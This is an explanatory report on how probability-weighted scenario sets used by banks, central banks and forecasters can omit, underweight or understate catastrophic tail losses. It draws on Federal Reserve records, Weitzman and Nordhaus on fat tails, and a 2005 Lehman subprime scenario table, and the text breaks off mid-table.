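# Whether probability-weighted scenario sets omit catastrophic tail outcomes

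## What is a probability-weighted scenario set, and how is it built?

A probability-weighted scenario set is a short list of possible futures, each described and given a percentage probability, that a forecaster uses together to represent what may happen. Banks use these sets to estimate how much of their lending will not be repaid, and companies use them for planning. Central banks use similar tools when they set interest rates. Scenario sets are popular partly because a board of directors can debate a housing slump with a 5% chance more easily than a probability curve over several hundred variables.

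*Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) counts 1,265 scenarios that staff presented to the interest-rate committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over those years. The earliest dates from April 1968, just after the collapse of an international arrangement to manage the price of gold. An official described two possible futures, one in which confidence in the gold price returned and one in which it didn't. More central banks have started using scenarios recently. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 25 central banks in which the share using scenario analysis rose from about 25% before the Covid-19 pandemic to about 45% in 2025.

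A set of four or seven scenarios can't include every possible outcome, and usually it doesn't need to. It becomes a problem if the set leaves out catastrophic outcomes, meaning those whose losses are many times as large as in the ordinary bad case. Examples are insolvency for a bank, or a collapse on the scale of a major financial crisis for a whole economy.

### Four futures for a lender

A hypothetical mortgage lender has $250 million of capital, the amount it can lose before becoming insolvent. Its risk staff write down four scenarios for the next two years.

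| Scenario | House prices | Unemployment | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong market | +6% | 4% | 20% | $10m | $2m |
| Base case | +2% | 5% | 50% | $20m | $10m |
| Recession | −10% | 8% | 25% | $60m | $15m |
| Housing slump | −25% | 11% | 5% | $200m | $10m |
| Total | | | 100% | | $37m |

Each row is a scenario, which describes a possible future and gives numbers for the things that matter to the lender. The base case is the scenario that the staff treat as central, and they arranged the other three around it. Each scenario has a weight, which is its probability or share of importance, and the weights in a set sum to 100%. The expected loss is the sum of each scenario's loss multiplied by its weight, which here is $37 million.

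That is nearly twice the loss in the base case. Much of the gap comes from the housing slump, which adds $10 million at a weight of 5%, as much as the base case adds at 50%. The lender's losses are non-linear, meaning they grow faster than the shock that causes them. Between the base case and the recession, each extra percentage point off house prices, with the unemployment that comes with it, adds about $3.3 million to the loss. Between the recession and the slump, it adds about $9.3 million.

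The slump is in the tail, the low-probability stretch at the bad end of the range, but the tail also includes worse outcomes, such as a 35% or 40% fall in house prices. Any loss above $250 million would cause the lender to fail, and none of the four scenarios includes a loss that large.

### Building the set, and where a catastrophe drops out

The forecaster first chooses the drivers, the few variables or events that he or she expects to determine the outcome. The lender's staff chose house prices and unemployment. Suppose the lender also depends on short-term borrowing in financial markets, and those markets could freeze. The staff didn't list a freeze as a driver, so no later step will add it, however careful the modelling.

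Institutions often choose scenarios without a formal rule. Adrian and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve typically had no formal criterion for which risks staff explored and no systematic record of why scenarios were added or dropped. An outsider who sees a risk disappear from the list therefore can't tell whether the danger receded or staff turned their attention elsewhere. The scenarios were still fairly broad. Herbst and colleagues sorted them into four combinations, by whether growth and inflation were above or below the baseline, and found that 88% of the 168 briefing books since 2000 covered at least three. This measures the direction of the scenarios but not their size, so a set could cover all four combinations and still include only small departures from the baseline.

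Next the forecaster fixes the base case. Fed staff consistently described theirs as the modal forecast, the single most likely path. Moody's Analytics, which sells economic scenarios to banks and other clients, uses two definitions. Its methodology page, *Economic Scenarios*, calls the baseline the "most likely outcome" and also places it at the 50th percentile, with half of the possible outcomes on either side. These are the same point in a symmetric distribution, but usually not in one with a long bad tail, where the most likely outcome tends to be better than the median and the median better than the average. Neither the most likely outcome nor the median depends on how bad the tail is, so both would stay the same if the worst 5% of outcomes became ten times worse.

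The baseline is the most likely path, but it still isn't very likely. For the years between 2000 and the pandemic, Herbst and colleagues checked which scenario at each meeting came closest to actual growth and inflation over the following year. The baseline was closest 16% of the time, and a random pick from the usual six or seven scenarios would have been closest about 14% of the time. Herbst and colleagues call the measure a rough heuristic, but it's a good reason to take the other scenarios in the table seriously.

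Forecasters then set the better and worse cases in one of roughly three ways: by percentile, past episode, or judgement.

Moody's uses percentiles for its standard scenarios. Its economists fix the baseline, run many simulations to get a probability distribution of economic outcomes, and then place scenarios at stated positions in it. Moody's Analytics lists upside scenarios at the 4th and 10th percentiles and downside scenarios at the 75th, 90th and 96th, plus a "constant severity" downside at the 99th. The count runs from good to bad, so the 96th percentile is a case with only 4% of outcomes worse than it. (Others count from the bottom. For November 2008, Liberty Street Economics (2023), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the 10th percentile of average US growth over the next four quarters at −9.9%, which means a one-in-ten chance of something even lower.)

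A scenario's percentile gives its position in the distribution of outcomes but doesn't determine how much weight it should carry in a sum. In Moody's Analytics' *U.S. Macro Forecast with Alternative Scenarios*, for example, the baseline has a 50% probability that conditions turn out worse and a 50% probability that they turn out better. Moody's Analytics' *Economic Scenarios for IFRS9*, a product for an accounting rule on loan losses, offers clients an example set with a rebound at 10% cumulative probability, a baseline at 50% and a moderate recession at 90%. These percentiles are easy to mistake for weights, but they add up to 150%, so someone still has to convert them.

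One simple way to weight the scenarios is to cut the distribution halfway between neighbouring scenarios, at the 30th and 70th percentiles. The rebound then gets 30%, the baseline 40% and the moderate recession 30%. The moderate recession now represents the worst 30% of outcomes, including the worst 1%, and each of them enters the sum with the loss of a moderate recession. The simulations may well have contained a catastrophe, but the forecaster dropped any such outcome by keeping only three points.

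Assigning fixed probabilities to a handful of percentile scenarios is the typical approach, according to the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), because working with many simulations can be too complex and slow for daily risk management.

A forecaster who bases a scenario on a past episode, such as an earlier recession, gives it the same severity. This keeps the scenario believable but limits it to the worst outcome on record, and the record can be short. In the third quarter of 2007, one national index of US house prices was 4.5% below its level a year earlier, the steepest such fall since the index began in 1987. A forecaster who took the worst case from that index would have assumed a fall of no more than 4.5% in a year.

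Judgement has no such cap, but Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* that policy institutions' scenarios often depart only modestly from the baseline. For example, a Fed scenario from November 1999 assumed a 20% fall in stock prices, which lowered projected growth for 2000 from 3.5% to 2.4%.

Then a model turns each scenario into numbers. The Fed's main model, FRB/US, has hundreds of equations for variables such as consumption, housing, jobs and prices. Large models like this usually rely on linear approximations around normal conditions, so doubling a shock about doubles the damage. They also represent bank runs and forced sales only in part. The 1999 stock-price scenario used a simple wealth effect, in which shareholders spend less when they lose wealth. By June 2018, a comparable Fed scenario also had lenders cutting credit and investors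 demanding more compensation for risk.

A linear model can understate the loss in a severe scenario. If the invented lender's staff fit one to mild years, they get the rate of $3.3 million for each percentage point that house prices fall. Applying that rate to the 25% fall gives a loss of $110 million instead of $200 million. The table still lists the slump and its weight, but it leaves out nearly half the loss.

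The Fed's record partly supports this worry. Herbst and colleagues found that during 2006–2009, scenarios about financial trouble were consistently more accurate than the baseline. Yet in both the financial crisis and the pandemic, even the most accurate scenario missed by a wide margin, more than 2.5 on their combined measure of growth and inflation errors. Staff often anticipated the right kind of trouble but underestimated its severity. This evidence alone doesn't show whether the assumed shocks were too small or the models understated their effects.

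### Putting on the weights

Some forecasters publish their weights. In a February 2026 presentation on the economics of AI, Moody's Analytics (2026) gave 25% to a scenario in which AI disappoints and its stock-market boom ends, 20% to an upheaval in the job market and 15% to a productivity boom. That leaves 40% for the baseline and anything else.

The best-documented case of weighting by judgement comes from the New York Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington wrote scenarios without probabilities. New York staff gave each scenario a weight and combined the scenarios into a probability distribution, which they printed in the Blackbook, a confidential briefing for the bank's president before each policy meeting.

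The New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2007) records how staff revised their scenarios and weights that December, as credit markets seized up for the second time in six months. Staff dropped a scenario called Over-Tightening and moved its weight to a new one, Credit Crunch. They then raised Credit Crunch's weight further and lowered the weight on a scenario about slumping productivity. They also made the shocks in their downside scenarios larger. They cited soft spending data, wider credit spreads, and a housing outlook even weaker than October's bleak one.

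Between the October and December meetings, the lowest point of the growth forecast's 5th percentile fell from −0.8% to −2%, a large change for two meetings. A lower central forecast explains part of the drop, but that forecast fell only from 2.6% growth in 2008 to 2.3%. Staff could also adjust the probability and the severity of the bad case separately, and they raised both. They wrote that a recession, if one came, might be more severe than those of 1990–91 and 2001. On the evidence of this document, a weighted set can include substantial downside risk with little change in the most likely path.

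A scenario's weight means little unless the reader also knows the base case, as later Blackbooks show. By October 2008, according to the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008), a credit crunch had become the central scenario, and staff had added a new, global credit scenario. In January 2009 the global version had a probability above 40%, and a scenario of worldwide deflation had less than 5%. Staff reported that their risk assessment had barely changed since December, despite renewed stress at the banks. According to the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2009), this was because they judged risks relative to the central forecast, which had got worse. A scenario with the same name now meant a contraction of almost 5%, compared with 4% before.

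A scenario set can understate severe outcomes by giving them too little weight or by leaving them out. Weights sum to 100%, so if the described scenarios use up the full 100%, every undescribed outcome is given a probability of zero. Few people would defend that zero if asked about it directly, but it follows from the format unless the forecaster adds a residual category, such as "anything else", with some weight of its own.

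The last step is to add up the weighted losses, and this step can also lose the tail. Some users instead average the inputs first and run the loss calculation once. For the lender, the weighted average change in house prices is a fall of 1.55%. Linear interpolation between the base case and the recession gives a loss of about $32 million for that fall, compared with $37 million from weighting the losses themselves. The first figure is lower because the averaged scenario is mild and doesn't include a slump. Weighting the losses is the correct method, but $37 million is still an average, and a reader who gets only that figure can't tell whether the lender might fail.

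### Points and regions

So far each scenario has been a single point, such as house prices down 10% and unemployment at 8%. The probability of that exact future is practically zero, since prices could just as well fall 9.7% or 10.4%. A weight of 25% makes sense only if the scenario stands for a range of futures that look more or less like a recession.

Adrian and colleagues treat scenarios this way. The assumptions behind a scenario ("financial stress is high", say) mark out a region, and within it many outcomes are possible, each with its own probability. The published path is just the middle of that spread. To combine the scenarios into one forecast, the forecaster takes a weighted mixture of the spreads. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets of assumptions, and y is the outcome, the rule is

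P(y) = P(y | A₁) P(A₁) + P(y | A₂) P(A₂) + …

The chance of an outcome is its chance within each region times the chance of landing in that region, summed over all the regions. The chance of landing in a region is that region's weight, so the weight here is an actual probability.

This works only if the regions are mutually exclusive, so that no future falls into two of them, and exhaustive, so that every future falls into one. Adrian and colleagues also require the whole calculation to use a single model. Otherwise, they prefer the term "weights" to "probabilities".

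The lender's scenarios are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A future in which house prices fall 18% and unemployment hits 9% could count as both the recession and the slump until the staff draw a line between them. And if the slump means a fall of "around 25%", no scenario covers a fall of 40%. The staff could fix this by redefining the slump as any fall of more than 17%, which would make the set exhaustive for house prices. But if the slump row still used the loss at a 25% fall, the set would understate the losses from larger falls, including those that would bankrupt the lender.

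Scenarios also overlap in practice. In the Federal Reserve Board's December 2007 set, one upside scenario included all the assumptions of another and added stronger exports.

### Stress tests and fan charts

Two other tools are related to scenario sets. One is the stress test, which calculates losses in a severe scenario, usually without assigning it a probability. Stress testing began at the International Monetary Fund in the late 1990s, and regulators in most major jurisdictions made it compulsory for banks after the 2007–09 crisis. Supervisors want to know whether a bank would survive, say, a deep recession with collapsing asset prices, and they don't need to know how likely the recession is. Our lender could test the effect of a 35% fall in house prices, discover that it would be insolvent, and raise capital, all without changing the $37 million figure. The stress test therefore wouldn't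 correct that figure if it were too low.

A fan chart, by contrast, gives probabilities without stories. It shows a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future, each covering a stated share of the possible outcomes. The Bank of England made the format famous in the 1990s. A fan chart can include a tail and show that the risk of a bad year has risen, but it can't show why, or what such a year would look like. The bands can also be too narrow at the bad end, because many come from near-linear models with nearly symmetric errors.

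In the January 2009 briefing, the Board's staff expected the US economy to shrink by 0.8% over 2009, with a 70% chance that growth would land between −2.2% and 0.7%, a roughly symmetric range. New York's weighted scenarios gave a central forecast of −1.3% and a range from −5.3% to 0.5%. The two ranges differ by only 0.2 percentage points at the top but by 3.1 at the bottom. New York's lower tail was much fatter because its staff had included severe scenarios and given them substantial weight, which shows that weighting scenarios doesn't have to thin out the tail.

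### Four ways a set can fail

When a catastrophe does go missing, it helps to know how, since the repairs differ.

The freeze in the lender's funding is an absent case, a catastrophic outcome that no scenario in the set describes. To account for it, whoever builds the set has to think of it, or at least reserve some probability for outcomes the scenarios leave out.

A worst case is too mild if more severe outcomes have a real chance of happening. Suppose the evidence gave a 35% fall in house prices a probability of 3%, but the lender's staff stopped at a 25% fall. The line between this and an absent case is blurry, because the 35% fall is also absent from the table. Here, though, the staff have already included the right driver, house prices, and only need to assume a larger fall.

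If the forecasters add the 35% fall but give it a probability of 0.5% when the evidence available at the time supported 3%, the scenario is underweighted. This is the hardest of the four cases to prove afterwards, because 0.5% events do sometimes happen, so the fall's arrival doesn't show that the weight was wrong. Any proof has to be based on what forecasters could have known beforehand.

Finally, the staff may include the 35% fall and weight it properly, but compute its loss with the model from the mild years. That loss is about $143 million, well within the lender's capital. At the steeper rate between the recession and the slump, it would be about $293 million, and the lender would be insolvent. The result is an understated loss, and adding scenarios won't correct it if they all run through the same model.

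Some scenario sets were never meant to cover extreme outcomes, and it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out catastrophes. Adrian and colleagues distinguish scenarios by purpose. Supervisors use stress tests to examine the tail deliberately, while scenarios for monetary policy typically show large but not extreme risks. A committee deciding whether to cut interest rates by a quarter of a point may learn more from a plausible credit squeeze than from a collapse of the banking system. Herbst and colleagues likewise read the Fed's scenarios as illustrations of particular risks, not as statements of probability.

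The reply is much weaker once the weights sum to 100% and somebody multiplies them by losses, because doing so treats the list as complete, whatever its builders intended. One list can also serve several purposes. Moody's Analytics' methodology page recommends the same family of scenarios for business planning, stress tests and probability-weighted credit losses, so clients have to work out which of these uses needs the far end of the tail.

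## How much does a missing or underweighted catastrophe change the result?

Omitting or underweighting a catastrophe changes the expected loss by an amount that is simple to calculate and can be small if the event is very rare. It can change the estimated chance of ruin much more. A scenario set can give the correct expected loss and still show no chance of failure when there is one.

Suppose a set describes every outcome except one catastrophe. Call the average loss over the described scenarios m, the catastrophic loss L, and the probability of the catastrophe p. The described scenarios then deserve a total weight of 1 − p, so the correct expected loss is

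(1 − p) × m + p × L = m + p × (L − m)

A forecaster who leaves out the catastrophe reports m, the average loss across all other outcomes. This understates the expected loss by p × (L − m), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

Three scenarios with losses of 1, 2 and 5 and weights of 20%, 60% and 20% have an average loss of 2.4. If a fourth scenario with a loss of 100 is added, the other weights shrink in proportion to make room for it.

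| Probability of the loss of 100 | Expected loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | – |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 3.4 | 41% |
| 2.3% | 4.6 | 94% |

At a probability of about 2.3%, the catastrophe contributes as much to the total as all the other scenarios together. At 0.1% it hardly matters, and a forecaster could reasonably leave it out to keep the table short. But that depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. A loss of 1,000 at 0.1% raises the average to 3.4, the same as a loss of 100 at 1%.

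The formula needs only small changes to cover the other failures. If the forecaster gives the catastrophe a weight of q when the correct weight is p, the error is (p − q) × (L − m). Listing the loss of 100 at 0.2% when the evidence supports 1% therefore corrects only a fifth of the error from omitting it. If the weight is right but the scenario is too mild, or a model understates its loss, the error is p times the amount by which the loss is understated. Entering a loss of 20 instead of 100, at the correct 1%, makes the expected loss too low by 0.8, about the same error as listing the full loss at 0.2%.

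### Three points for a whole curve

Most losses fall along a continuous range rather than into a few ordinary cases and one separate catastrophe, so the forecaster has to choose a few points to represent that range. If the points are chosen well, the approximation can be very accurate.

In *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, Keefer and Bodily (1983) proposed a rule that gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. The outer weights are much larger than 5% because each outer point represents milder outcomes as well as more extreme ones. They tested the rule on 78 beta distributions, which have a fixed minimum and maximum and can take many shapes in between. Its estimates of the mean were off by about 0.02% on average and by less than 0.1% in the worst case.

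Some popular alternatives did far worse. A classic project-planning formula, which uses the two extremes and the most likely value, had an average error more than a thousand times as large. Another method used a triangular distribution that ended at the 5th and 95th percentiles. It estimated the mean fairly well but understated the variance, a measure of spread, by more than half because it omitted the tails.

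Keefer and Bodily also tested the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. Cutting Moody's Analytics' example set halfway between its scenarios gave the same weights. With these weights, the approximation also did well, though less well on the variance. According to *Reexamining Discrete Approximations*, the oil and gas industry uses this version heavily.

These results are a good argument against dismissing short scenario sets as crude. But beta distributions have a fixed worst value, and the tests assumed that the forecaster knew the percentiles exactly. The rule does much worse when the loss rises steeply beyond the last point the rule uses.

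To see this, let X be a quantity, such as the severity of a recession, that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If the loss is exp(X), each extra unit of severity multiplies the loss by about 2.7. The multiplier is about 7.4 for exp(2X) and about 20 for exp(3X). The table compares the true average loss with the estimate from Keefer and Bodily's rule.

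| Loss | True average | Three-point estimate | Estimate as share of truth | Share of true average from the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(X) | 1.65 | 1.62 | 98.5% | 26% |
| exp(2X) | 7.39 | 5.60 | 76% | 64% |
| exp(3X) | 90.0 | 26.3 | 29% | 91% |

The three points describe the recession equally well in every row. They also locate the 95th percentile of the loss correctly, since a worse recession always means a larger loss, but they leave out the losses beyond it. With exp(3X), the loss is 139 at the 95th percentile and 1,074 at the 99th, and half of the average loss comes from recessions more than three standard deviations worse than normal. Under a normal distribution, outcomes that far above the mean occur only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021). To get the right average from the same three points, the forecaster would have to give the 95th percentile a weight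 of about 65%.

Few real losses rise like exp(3X) for long, and a lender can't lose more than it has lent. But the hypothetical mortgage lender's losses do grow faster as house prices fall further, so a short scenario set that reproduces the average and spread of house prices could still miss much of the expected loss. The lender's staff should therefore test how well the set reproduces the losses themselves.

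### A correct average can hide insolvency

The lender had an expected loss of $37 million and capital of $250 million. Suppose, as before, that a 35% fall in house prices has a probability of 3% and would cost $293 million. The omission formula gives an error of 3% × (293 − 37), or about $8 million, so the correct expected loss is about $45 million.

Adding the scenario raises the probability of insolvency from zero to 3%, because the lender fails in that scenario and survives all the others. A board that saw only the averages might reasonably be unconcerned, since capital still covers the expected loss more than five times over.

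The staff could hide the failure even if they got the expected loss right. Suppose they combine the 25% and 35% falls into one "severe slump" row and use the probability-weighted average of their losses. The row has a weight of 7.85% and a loss of about $236 million. The expected loss is still $45 million, but every row now shows a loss smaller than the lender's capital.

How much a missing or underweighted catastrophe matters depends on how often the lender can repeat the decision. Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2018), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, point out that minimising the expected loss makes sense for a decision an organisation will repeat many times, because large losses average out over time. It is a poor guide to a decision made once or a few times if a large loss could mean bankruptcy. A bankrupt lender doesn't get the later good years that would bring its losses back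 to the average.

For such decisions, analysts often use measures that depend only on the bad end of the distribution. Value-at-risk is the loss at a chosen percentile, such as the 95th. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss beyond that percentile, in this case across the worst 5% of outcomes.

Adding a missing catastrophe can affect value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk very differently. In the small set with losses of 1, 2 and 5, both equal 5 at the 95% level. Adding a loss of 100 at 1% leaves value-at-risk at 5, because the 95th percentile still falls in the ordinary bad case, but raises conditional value-at-risk to 24. For the lender, adding the 35% fall raises the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from $200 million to $256 million. That is more than its capital, so a lender using this measure would see the problem.

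These measures need many scenarios in the tail, and ordinary methods produce too few. Of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random, only about 50 will be in the worst 5%, and the other 950 contribute almost nothing to the result. Fairbrother and colleagues propose first identifying a "risk region", which contains every future that would produce a tail loss under at least one of the available decisions, and then concentrating the scenarios there. If the lender is choosing among several loan books, the region includes futures that would be terrible for at least one of them.

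The computer then draws scenarios until it has, say, 1,000 inside the risk region. It keeps those and merges the rest into a single scenario that carries their combined weight. Fairbrother and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this merging leaves the tail measure unchanged. In their investment portfolio tests, the method gave better and more stable decisions than ordinary random sampling.

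Nearly all the scenarios in the resulting set are bad, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes their number for their probability. It is harder to find the risk region, which depends on the losses, the available decisions and the distribution of outcomes. The method also draws only from the distribution the analyst supplies. If the lender's staff never included a freeze in short-term funding, drawing a million scenarios from the tail of house prices won't produce one.

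### The chance that the model is wrong

So far p has been a known number. In practice it comes from a model or an expert's argument, and either could be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when the estimated probability is very small, the chance that the model or argument is wrong can matter far more than the estimate itself.

A calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X now stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

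P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The model gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a million, but the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The sound case contributes about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million. The total is therefore about 11 in a million, or eleven times the model's estimate.

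To judge whether a 1% chance of a serious flaw is reasonable, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in science and medicine. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retractions should understate the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never withdrawn. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Together, these figures make a flaw rate of one in a million very hard to believe, though none of them measures how often risk models fail.

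Ord and colleagues also distinguish mistakes in the calculations from mistakes in the model or the underlying theory, so checking the arithmetic catches only some of the possible errors. A lender's spreadsheet could have no arithmetic errors and still rest on a model in which funding markets never freeze.

Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a million, because the true risk can be at most one in a million lower but could be much higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate.

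Independent arguments help answer another objection, that no amount of work could ever make a risk acceptably small because every argument might be flawed. If a second model also has a 1% chance of being wrong, and its errors are independent of the first model's, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. If the risk when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total risk drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two models that share the same data or the same blind spot would give much less reassurance.

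The weakest part of the argument is the one-in-a-thousand figure. It is the risk if the analyst has misunderstood the situation, and there is rarely much evidence for it. Ten of the eleven parts in a million come directly from this figure. If the risk in the flawed case were also one in a million, allowing for error would not change the result. The argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it provides little basis for choosing another number.

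In an extreme case, some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The calculation may well be right, but nobody can be sure of it to one part in 10⁴⁰, so almost all of the remaining risk, however small, comes from the possibility of a mistake.

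The correction makes little difference to most of the weights in a bank's scenario set. Adding 10 in a million to a 5% probability of a housing slump gives 5.001%. The correction matters most for omitted scenarios, since their probability is zero only if the set is complete. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the set leaves out something important, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it does, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 1%. That was enough to raise the expected loss from 2.4 to 3.4 in the small example.

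### When the tail has no clear end

All of these calculations assume that the catastrophic loss has a definite size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that for some risks it doesn't, and that the expected loss can then grow without limit. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

He imagined two periods, the present and about two centuries from now, and asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on how poor future people might be, because an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption C. In the standard utility function he used, the value of an extra unit is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption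 halves, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.

If growth in consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited experience. Averaging over all the spreads that might be true gives a Student's t distribution, which has a fatter tail. Extreme outcomes are still rare, but their probability falls much more slowly as they get worse. Weitzman showed that the value of an extra unit then rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More data improves the estimate of the middle of the distribution but never settles the shape of the far tail, because disasters are too rare to provide many observations.

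The theorem needs strong assumptions. People must remain averse to risk however poor they become, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Analysts must also be unable to rule out a very large spread of outcomes in advance. Finally, the damage must have no upper limit, which would not hold if the risk affected only a small part of society's wealth.

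Weitzman removed the infinity himself by adding a cap, a floor under consumption that he linked to the amount society would pay to avoid its own destruction. One plausible value for that amount put the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a value ten times as high put it at 0.1%. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the higher floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the lower one. The result is finite, but it can depend heavily on a number that nobody knows. The worst scenario in an ordinary scenario set is also a cap, usually chosen with less thought.

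The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he challenged the assumption about utility with the example of a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay however unlikely the impact, even at a probability of 10 to the power of minus one million. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, which suggests that they don't treat disaster as infinitely bad.

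Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't make the result infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption, C, is proportional to C^k near zero, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying this density by the value of an extra unit of consumption gives a term proportional to C^(k − η), where η is risk aversion, and the total is finite whenever η is less than k + 1. Nordhaus estimated the tail from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He took k to be about 3, so the result would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered unrealistically high.

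The margin may be smaller than that. Nordhaus's graph plots cumulative probabilities, so its exponent corresponds to k + 1 in the formula, and the threshold would be 3. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, which is too imprecise to rule out a threshold of 2. There were very few such disasters, and none affected the whole world at once. This resembles Weitzman's original complaint that experience contains too little information about the far tail.

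Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how much the planet could warm. Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%, but called these numbers extremely crude. Nordhaus objected to how Weitzman had combined 22 studies, and used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. In Nordhaus's view, a physical limit on warming would rule out an infinite result. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage, since nobody knows what a world that hot would be like.

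Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, because the theorem's conclusion depends on how people value outcomes that no society has ever had to value. Weitzman's warning about caps holds even without the theorem. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars, and Nordhaus agreed that tail events can be extremely important.

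Nordhaus also described a practical way to check how much the tail matters. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and keeps buildings 100 metres from a fault. Analysts can repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance soon settles, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the code depends on the cut-off they choose. The same check works for a scenario set. In the small example, adding a loss of 100 at 1%, then 1,000 at 0.1%, then 10,000 at 0.01% raises the average by about 1 each time, so the average shows no sign of settling.

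Tail outcomes can greatly increase expected damage even when that expectation is finite. Quiggin's *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events* sets aside fat tails, unlimited losses and anything with a probability of 1% or less. It assumes that the 90th percentile of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is twice the median. If damage rises with the square of warming, it is four times as large at the 90th percentile as at the median. If people in that outcome are also poor enough to value extra income twice as much, the damage counts eight times as much. On these assumptions, the worst 10% of outcomes account for about half of the expected damage, and an estimate based on the median would be about half the correct figure.

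## What did mortgage scenarios before the 2008 crisis leave out?

Before the 2008 crisis, banks and rating agencies considered falling house prices, but some of their scenarios left out a large fall, and others gave it little weight or underestimated the losses it would cause. One of the clearest records of this is a table of five scenarios for US house prices, published in August 2005 by Mago and Shu, two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The table gives each scenario a probability and an estimated loss on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records.

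House prices began to fall in 2006 and mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2007, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. A catastrophe here means losses large enough to wipe out most of the securities that banks built from mortgages, or the firms that held those securities.

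Foote, Gerardi and Willen reproduce the Lehman table in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). The loss is the share of the original loans that investors would never get back. The last column was added for this report.

| Scenario | House prices | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
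| Base | Growth slows to 5% by end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Pessimistic | 0% a year for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| Meltdown | −5% a year for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% | 0.9% |
| Total | | 100% | | 6.0% |

The expected loss is 6.0%, only slightly above the 5.6% in the base case. The two bad scenarios raise it, but the two good ones, which together have 30% of the weight, offset most of the increase. Losses of 1% to 6% had been typical of earlier subprime deals, and at that level even the riskier securities made money.

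### Moving weight to the meltdown

If Mago and Shu had moved 15 percentage points of weight from the base case to the meltdown, the base case would have had a weight of 35% and the meltdown 20%. The expected loss would have risen by 15% × (17.1 − 5.6), or about 1.7 points, to 7.7%. Someone buying all the loans would have wanted a lower price but might still have bought them.

A bank typically pooled about 2,000 loans and sold claims on the pool in slices, or tranches. Most investors bought only some of the slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first and reach the next one only when the lowest has nothing left. The table below applies the Lehman scenarios to three invented slices. It leaves out the interest income that absorbs some losses in real deals.

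| Holding | Loses money in | Expected loss, meltdown at 5% | Expected loss, meltdown at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | All scenarios | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Slice taking losses from 8% to 11% of the pool | Pessimistic, meltdown | 20% | 35% |
| Slice taking losses from 12% to 16% | Meltdown | 5% | 20% |
| Slice taking losses above 20% | None | 0% | 0% |

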